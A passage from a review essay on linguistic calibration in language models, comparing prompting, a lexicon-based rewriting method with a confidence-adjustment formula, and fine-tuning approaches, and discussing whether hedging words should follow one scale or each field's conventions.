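Tao and colleagues are more optimistic about prompts, but they compare hedges with accuracy, not internal confidence. On difficult factual questions, an instruction to hedge when uncertain reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20, but GPT-5's hardly changed (0.471 to 0.467). These findings and those of Yona and colleagues could both be right, although Tao and colleagues present them as a contrast. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, adding "perhaps" improves its calibration against accuracy but lowers its faithfulness score.

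The two goals can therefore conflict. *MetaFaith* found that two methods designed to match confidence with accuracy drastically reduced faithfulness, in some cases from about 0.6 to 0.1. That drop is hard to interpret because the score for single-claim answers can't fall below 0.25 if all ten confidence levels are represented, so some levels were probably missing.

### Rewriting with a lexicon of hedges

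Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, leave the model alone and correct its answers afterwards. They first built a lexicon of hedging expressions, inserted each one into statements that nobody could check, and had three language models rate how confident the results sounded. The correction then has three steps:

1. Estimate confidence, for example by asking the question 20 times and grouping the answers by meaning.
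2. Adjust this estimate using questions with known answers.
3. Find the five hedges in the lexicon that sound closest to the adjusted confidence, and have a model rewrite the answer with their help.

The adjustment uses the formula

adjusted confidence = σ(w × ln(c / (1 − c)) + b)

where c is the original confidence and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). The numbers w and b come from the questions with known answers. If 16 of 20 answers agree, c is 0.8. With w = 1 and b = −1, which would suit an overconfident model, the adjusted confidence is 0.60, so the rewrite would use something like "probably" and not "almost certainly".

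This method corrects towards accuracy, although the paper also uses the word "faithfulness" to mean how little a reader would be surprised to learn whether the answer was right.

The table shows how much the correction reduced calibration error, averaged over five open models, when the adjustment came from one dataset and the test questions from another:

| Adjustment learned from | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
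|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 30% | 59% | 50% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every combination helped, which makes this the best evidence that a remedy can carry over to new material. In two cases, an adjustment learned on another dataset worked better than one learned on the dataset itself. Yeh and colleagues explain that little can be learned from a dataset on which models are only slightly miscalibrated. But an adjustment will carry over only if the models err in the same direction on both datasets. One learned where a model is overconfident would do harm where the model already hedges too much, as GPT-6 Astra did when revising papers for review.

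The three models that rated the lexicon also rated the final answers. The researchers checked the models' ratings against human ratings, but if the models misread a hedge both times, the method would look better than it is. The lexicon also covers common expressions and gives each one rating. A radiologist and a patient may read "cannot exclude" very differently, and Yeh and colleagues suggest building vocabularies for particular fields and audiences.

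### Training models to hedge

Fine-tuning removes the need for a special prompt or a second step. In *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur (2024) trained models on answers with hedges matched to the models' own confidence. The models then produced well-calibrated hedges, especially in answers with a single claim.

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a method that adds hedges to a model's own answers to match its confidence. The method worked with different sets of hedges, with numbers instead of words, and with different ways of choosing the next token. That flexibility would help if each genre needed its own hedges, but the tests used factual questions, so they don't show whether a trained model would hedge appropriately in a news story.

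Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 8,000 examples based on 200 questions. When the model wasn't asked to hedge, its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 on a different dataset. On new questions from the dataset used in training, the error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, so the model still sounded far too sure. The prompt used to generate the example sentences supplied the correct answer, whether or not Qwen3 knew it. Training on such sentences could teach a model to state things it doesn't know. Using the model's own answers mostly avoids this risk.

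### One scale or many?

These remedies assume that a given level of confidence should always sound the same. Ulmer and colleagues note that people differ in how they use words like "probably", but each person is usually fairly consistent, so others can learn what that person means. They argue that models should likewise use similar expressions for similarly likely events in every conversation. This consistency matters more for a chatbot than for a journal, because the same user may ask a chatbot about a contract, a rash and a film within an hour, and can't be expected to know the conventions of all three fields.

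They also want models to express uncertainty more as people do, which they call anthropomimetic uncertainty, but they don't want models to seem more human. They argue that users already treat chatbots as conversation partners and will interpret a chatbot's hedges as they would a person's.

Hedging consistently can conflict with hedging as people do, though, since people change their hedges to suit the listener and the stakes. Ulmer and colleagues also recommend adapting to each user, because people with different attitudes to risk act differently on the same hedge. A model that did this could still be consistent with each user, but it would no longer use the same scale of hedges for everybody.

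The argument for keeping a field's conventions is that readers interpret hedging words according to context. In research that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. A model that used "possible" for the same probability in both cases would be consistent, but its readers would infer different probabilities. Some fields, such as medicine and intelligence analysis, also have official scales for these words, and a model writing for those fields should use them.

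Much of the disagreement disappears if the scale applies to what readers understand rather than to the words themselves. To convey 70% in every genre, a model could choose whichever phrase that genre's readers take to mean 70%. The lexicon method could do this with a separate set of ratings for each audience. Disagreement among readers within one audience limits how well this can work. Tao and colleagues note that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

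When a model drafts a discussion section for a researcher, the hedges should mostly reflect the researcher's evidence rather than the model's internal confidence. They can also reasonably follow the field's conventions, including the polite ones. A single scale makes most sense when the model is answering a question itself. If the user needs both a draft and the model's own judgment, the model could write the passage in the field's style and state separately how likely it thinks the main claim is. A number may be best for this, since Ulmer and colleagues report that people tend to prefer giving probabilities in words but receiving them as numbers. They also warn that a number can look more precise than the estimate behind it.
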